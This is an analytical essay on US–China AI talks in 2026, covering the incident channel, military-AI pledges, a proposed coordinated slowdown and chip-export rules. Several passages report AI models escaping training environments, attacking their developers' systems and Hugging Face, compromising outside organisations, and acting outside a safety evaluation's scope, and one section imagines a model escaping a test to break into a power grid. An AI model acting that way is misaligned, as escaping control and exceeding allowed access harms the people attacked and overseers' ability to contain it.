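On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos that blocks sensitive requests about cybersecurity and biology. Three days later the US government restricted foreign access to both models, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from public use. Officials soon lifted the restriction on Fable but continued to limit Mythos 5 to approved American users. Washington was now withholding advanced models as well as the best chips from China while seeking talks with it about the dangers of AI. Chinese banks and utilities could have used a model like Mythos to find their own security flaws, but MacCarthy and Schonander quote Triolo as calling that idea "politically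 radioactive" and advise leaving it off the agenda.

It was also unclear who would speak for China. According to one rumour, Beijing might send Cai Qi, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee. He had political authority but no technical background, and MacCarthy and Schonander urged Washington to send senior officials to match him, along with experts. Asia Society's analysts described a gap between expertise and authority in both governments, which sending senior officials alone would not close.

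Kimmel wrote that by early September few details of the dialogue were available still, and that Chinese state media had recently accused the United States of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. He wanted Washington to invite public comments on what the talks should cover, as it had for a new US–China trade board after the summit. That month the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, still treated the first session as something to prepare for, and Bessent was due to lead the American side.

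## The superintelligence dialogue and the question of a slowdown, September to December 2026

The AI talks that Trump and Xi had promised in May began on 20 September, during trade negotiations in New York. Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng and said afterwards that they had concentrated on trade and AI (The Korea Times, *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI*, 2026). Four days later, China's commerce ministry described the session as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

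In Geneva, Beijing had chosen a diplomat who managed relations with North America to lead. The trade negotiators already met often (New York was their eighth round), and He Lifeng was a senior counterpart for Bessent. But their job is to exchange concessions, so the arrangement would suit a government that wanted to trade safety promises for chips. Neither side appears to have published what its delegation said about AI in New York, or whether anyone present knew how to test a model.

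### Two accounts of the Washington summit

Xi paid a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September, his first since 2015. At the White House he urged AI safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). But they agreed to continue the dialogue and open a channel for AI incidents, and each government published its own account of the agreement. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, and the Chinese account is in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

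| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Terminology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No mention of this |

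These accounts match much more closely than the two governments' accounts of Geneva did. The names differ mostly because Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a term for AI in general. Elsewhere in the debate the word has a much narrower meaning, so the American title makes the talks sound more ambitious than they are. If the two governments ever wanted to limit "super intelligence", they would first have to agree on whether the term covered ordinary chatbots.

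Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, quickly wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reports, and rejected any "globalist scheme of control". A deal between two governments need not be global governance, so his position leaves room for the incident channel and perhaps for reciprocal promises, but very little for an international inspectorate like the one Kissinger and Allison had imagined in 2023.

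CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, but said analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026), by Dylan Welch, had recommended roughly this approach two days before Xi's visit ended. Welch thought expectations should be low, because the two countries had different priorities, politics and business models, but he wanted them to build channels before they needed them.

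### What the incident channel would have to do

Berkowitz reports that some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". However, nobody has said who would staff it, what would count as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article also summarises Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one side could misread a technical failure as an attack.

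Suppose that an American company's model escapes from a test and breaks into a Chinese power company. Engineers there see an intrusion from American computers and suspect American intelligence. The channel helps only if all of the following happen before Beijing decides how to respond:

1. The American company notices what its model has done.
2. It tells the US government, which judges the event serious enough to report.
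3. The message reaches a Chinese official with the authority to act on it.
4. That official believes it.

The last step is the hardest, because a government that had launched a deliberate attack would have a strong reason to blame a runaway model. Routine reports of minor incidents would help, since each side would learn what an honest report from the other looks like. Technical records of the intrusion would help more, but they might reveal how the model works.

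The events of summer 2026 show that even the first step can fail. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a training environment and attacked the company's own systems and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models. According to the German Marshall Fund, Anthropic found only later that its models had compromised three organisations that month. A channel between governments can pass on only what companies have noticed and disclosed. Chinese rules already require some incident reporting, while the American testing framework is voluntary, so Washington may have more work to do at home before it can use the channel reliably.

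The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. If an AI system broke into a military network, either the military line or the AI channel might be needed, but the published texts do not connect the two. Given the failed hotline call over the balloon in 2023, the memorandum may matter as much as the AI channel.

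### Shenzhen and the unwritten promise

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent had said that the two countries would use the dialogue to share methods for testing models and set up a direct channel for alerts, while continuing to compete (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). On 17 November, EconoTimes noted that the governments had still not announced a separate date for the November exchange, and that China's public summary did not include the work on testing.

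Neither government appears to have published an account of a separate session by early December. They may have counted the presidents' conversation, or the officials' discussions around it, as the exchange they had promised, or experts may have met without announcing it. The public results were limited and did not include the exchange of testing methods that Bessent had described.

At the meeting, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi asked for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the presidents agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without going into what it meant.

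The next day, Bessent made the most substantial claim, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human control of military AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), more than a week after the meeting neither side had explained how the reported agreement would work.

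Bessent also described the agreement in two ways in the same interview. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and later that "no major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. The first version would require a person to take part every time a defensive system fired at an incoming missile. The second would let a commander order an attack and leave machines to choose the targets. This second version would barely constrain either military, since neither has an obvious reason to let software start a war, and it resembles the narrow Chinese position on autonomous weapons that Gregory Allen criticised in 2019.

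The November 2024 statement on nuclear weapons covered much less than the agreement Bessent described, but both governments published it. For now, Bessent's agreement is better treated as one official's account of a conversation. Xi's general call for human control is consistent with that account, but Chinese officials had been using the phrase for years. Before the Woodside meeting in 2023, a newspaper forecast a similar pledge that the meeting did not produce.

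### How a slowdown reached the agenda

The summer's incidents also revived the idea of slowing AI development. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking Washington to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They mainly worried that as AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors, development could become too fast for people to follow. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

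The administration gave the same answer as opponents of the 2023 pause letter. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Bessent said on 8 September. Trump wrote that whoever wins AI wins, and rejected calls to slow down.

The Center for American Progress thought Bessent's remark could be read hopefully, because if China's unwillingness was the obstacle to a slowdown, China could remove it by agreeing to one. It admitted that the remark might equally mean Washington would never slow down. It thought asking Beijing was the easiest way to find out, and wanted American officials to do so in September, opening the discussion with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack.

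### The argument from self-interest

The center bases its case on the Communist Party's self-interest, not on trust. It argues that the party mainly wants to stay in power, and that an AI system causing chaos across China would threaten its rule. The party probably thinks it has its own laboratories under control and so fears that an American company will rush out a dangerous model under pressure from investors. Beijing would therefore want to know how Washington intends to prevent that.

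This is a persuasive reason for Beijing to talk, but a weaker reason for it to slow down. A government that trusts its own laboratories and fears American ones has an interest in restraint only by the United States. The center also offers little direct evidence of what party leaders believe about American laboratories. Evidence that Chinese systems misbehave too would strengthen the case for mutual limits, and by September testers had found some. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had acted outside the intended scope of a safety evaluation.

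A post by China's state broadcaster, CCTV, gave some idea of Beijing's terms. Many observers took it as a signal about the September talks. It set two conditions:

- The two sides must distinguish a "genuine security threat" from ordinary technological competition.
- Any rules must bind American companies too, and Washington should investigate companies such as Anthropic and submit them to outside audits before asking China to restrict its models.

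The center considered the second condition mostly met. State attorneys general were investigating OpenAI, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. That judgment seems generous, because the audits were more than a year away, one state's law does not bind the federal government, and the administration was keeping its own rules for releasing models secret. Chinese officials could fairly say that they could not know how strict those rules were.

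The center proposed five results for the September meetings. Most of them are still outstanding.

| Proposal | Position in early December |
|---|---|
| A "red phone" for urgent safety concerns | Both governments agreed to a channel, but have published no definition of an incident |
| A shared definition of a "genuine security threat" that would require slowing down | None published |
| A working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting | The governments promised a November exchange and did not mention pacing |
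| A joint declaration in favour of publishing research on alignment (making AI pursue the goals its makers intend) and control | None published |
| A joint statement by the presidents on loss of control | Separate lists of results, whose AI passages do not mention loss of control |

The fourth proposal conflicts with RAND's 2025 caution about sharing safety techniques. The center replies that publishing would be worthwhile even if China published nothing, because safer Chinese models, especially those anyone can download, would also be safer for Americans. Which side is right depends on the technique, since a method for detecting deception helps a rival less than a training method that makes a model reliable enough to sell.

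The full title of the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), published ten days before the White House meeting, also warns against counting the two men out. By December, doubt about a slowdown looked like the better forecast.

### What a coordinated slowdown would require

The employees' letter did not specify how to pace AI development. Any arrangement between the two countries would have to settle four issues, and the governments' interests differ on each.

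Both sides would need to agree on what would trigger a slowdown. It could be a test result, such as one showing that a model can improve itself without human help, or an incident like the Hugging Face attack. A narrow definition would be easier to negotiate, and the center suggests starting with one and expanding it. But Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab points out that Chinese writers use several definitions of "loss of control", so two delegations could agree on the phrase but mean different events by it. The evidence would also usually be held inside a company and concern a model the public has never seen.

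An inspector can count the chips in a data centre and estimate how much computing power a training run used. Measuring how far a company's AI systems are automating its research is much harder, because the same models on the same chips also write code for customers. A limit on computing power would be easier to check than a limit on automated research, but developers keep learning to do more with the same hardware.

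The kind of limit would also determine which country gains. In May, Chris McGuire estimated that China was about eight months behind the United States. On that estimate, if both countries paused their most advanced work for six months, the United States would still be eight months ahead when work resumed, and Beijing would have agreed to stay behind. If they instead capped capabilities at the level of today's best American models, American developers would have to stop at once while Chinese developers continued until they caught up, and Washington would have given up its lead. A rule against letting AI systems develop their successors without human approval would avoid part of this problem, although the country that is behind may be the most tempted to automate its research.

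Anthropic supports coordinated pacing if the mechanism is "lawful, verifiable, effective". No mechanism between the United States and China is verifiable yet. Baker and colleagues thought in 2025 that reliable checks were achievable with more research, but a slowdown would need them soon. An arrangement that started before these were ready would have to rely on intelligence agencies, company insiders and the limited access that each side was willing to give.

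Chinese companies release many of their best models with their weights, the internal numbers that let anyone run and modify them. A pause by the United States and China would not stop developers elsewhere from improving models that are already public. Nobody can recall a released model, so the two countries would have to decide in advance how capable a model can be before developers must keep its weights private.

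Neither government seems eager to restrict open models. China has made them central to its international AI strategy, and Xi emphasised openness when he launched the World AI Cooperation Organization. In the same speech he asked for AI to be "secure and controllable", which some experts took as a hint that Beijing might restrict open models if they caused security problems. Washington considered acting against Chinese open models but exempted them from its release framework after American technology companies objected. As a result, Chinese open models face fewer restrictions in the United States than the leading American models do.

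### The distillation accusation

On 8 September, the day Bessent ruled out a pause, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. Developers routinely use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. It is not itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict using it to build competing products. White House officials had made a similar accusation after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July.

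The accusation damaged trust. Washington was asking for restraint from companies it had just publicly accused of large-scale copying, and anyone who doubted that those companies would keep a safety agreement now had a new example. The example is weaker evidence about the Chinese state, because breaking a company's terms of service is not the same as breaking a government's promise. Beijing probably saw the warning as a commercial complaint presented as a security notice, which is the confusion the first CCTV condition addressed. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation to the Americans as a standard technique.

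The distillation accusation has a less obvious effect on the argument about slowing down. One unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. If so, Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, and an American pause would slow Chinese developers too once they had caught up with existing models and had nothing better to copy. That would undermine Bessent's reason for refusing to pause. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one factor among several. If they are right, Bessent's argument is stronger and the accusation matters less. An official who makes both the accusation and Bessent's argument needs to explain how they are consistent.

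Washington gained little bargaining power from it. Its most obvious threat was to restrict Chinese models, and it had already backed away from that under pressure at home.

### The rule on remote access

On 16 November, the Commerce Department extended its restrictions on advanced chips to overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, AsiaOne reports. Earlier controls had mostly concerned where a chip was, so a Chinese laboratory could train models on Nvidia hardware in another country. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips that go into data centres providing significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

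Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expected the interval between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost such access entirely. From Beijing's perspective, that would already be a slowdown on one side only, and a joint pause would look like a second restraint on Chinese companies.

For those who think like McGuire, the rule improves Washington's position, because a China that expects to fall further behind has more reason to accept limits on both countries. The rule also gives Washington something to offer later, though loosening it would raise the same objections as other chips-for-safety deals. Washington did not ask for any safety measure in return when it imposed the rule. Bessent also said that China was ordering few H200 chips because it was trying to build up its own industry, which he thought was many years behind. The faster China builds up that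 industry, the less leverage the rule gives Washington in a negotiation.

The rule also complicates verification. American officials may learn from licence applications which Chinese companies are using large clusters abroad, and this information is useful for checking a limit on training. They lose it if those companies move their work to Chinese chips in data centres in China.

Even so, Beijing went ahead with the New York talks twelve days after the distillation accusation, and with the Shenzhen meeting in the week of the new chip rule. In 2022, by contrast, it had cut off military and climate talks over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. This suggests that both governments can now keep AI talks separate from disputes over chips, at least while the talks require so little of either side.

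### Who changed their minds

The clearest change came from people who run AI companies. In 2024 Dario Amodei wanted democracies to stay ahead and bargain from strength. In September 2026 he asked for frontier AI development to slow so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman, who had warned the Senate in 2023 that regulation might let China move faster, agreed with him. Elon Musk also agreed, but he had already supported a pause in 2023. Their reasons were about the technology, chiefly that AI systems were becoming harder to control, and they had not obviously changed their view of Beijing.

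The response of OpenAI and Anthropic to the July incidents is a partial test of the premise that a lead gives developers time for safety. Both companies paused training on their new models, strengthened their safeguards and largely resumed. Their willingness to stop when they found a serious problem supports the case for racing, although critics of racing can point out that they stopped only briefly and that neither adopted a formal pause.

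There is less sign that China specialists changed their views. Helen Toner, who had argued in 2023 that American regulation would not hand China the lead, now thought that "a huge way to influence China" was for Americans to be honest about what they were seeing and doing. That is close to the information exchange Sheehan had recommended in July under the name AI safety in parallel. Kyle Chan had proposed shared release guidelines and a hotline after the May summit. By November he was suggesting a smaller first step in the same direction. EconoTimes reports that he thought cooperation might begin with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, and warned that distrust could hinder even those.

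One likely reason is that most of the autumn's new evidence was about American AI systems. Specialists learned a great deal from the Hugging Face attack about what loss of control might look like, but almost nothing about whether Beijing would keep an agreement. Evidence on that question would have to come from the dialogue itself, for example if a Chinese delegation described its own failures in detail.

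American officials changed their practice more than their public statements. The administration had come to office opposed to AI regulation, but by September it was running what the Center for American Progress calls a secret licensing system for frontier models. Kratsios still rejected international control, and Bessent maintained after Shenzhen that an American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Bessent is due to return to the subject in mid-December, when Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time in 2026, at the G20 summit in Miami.
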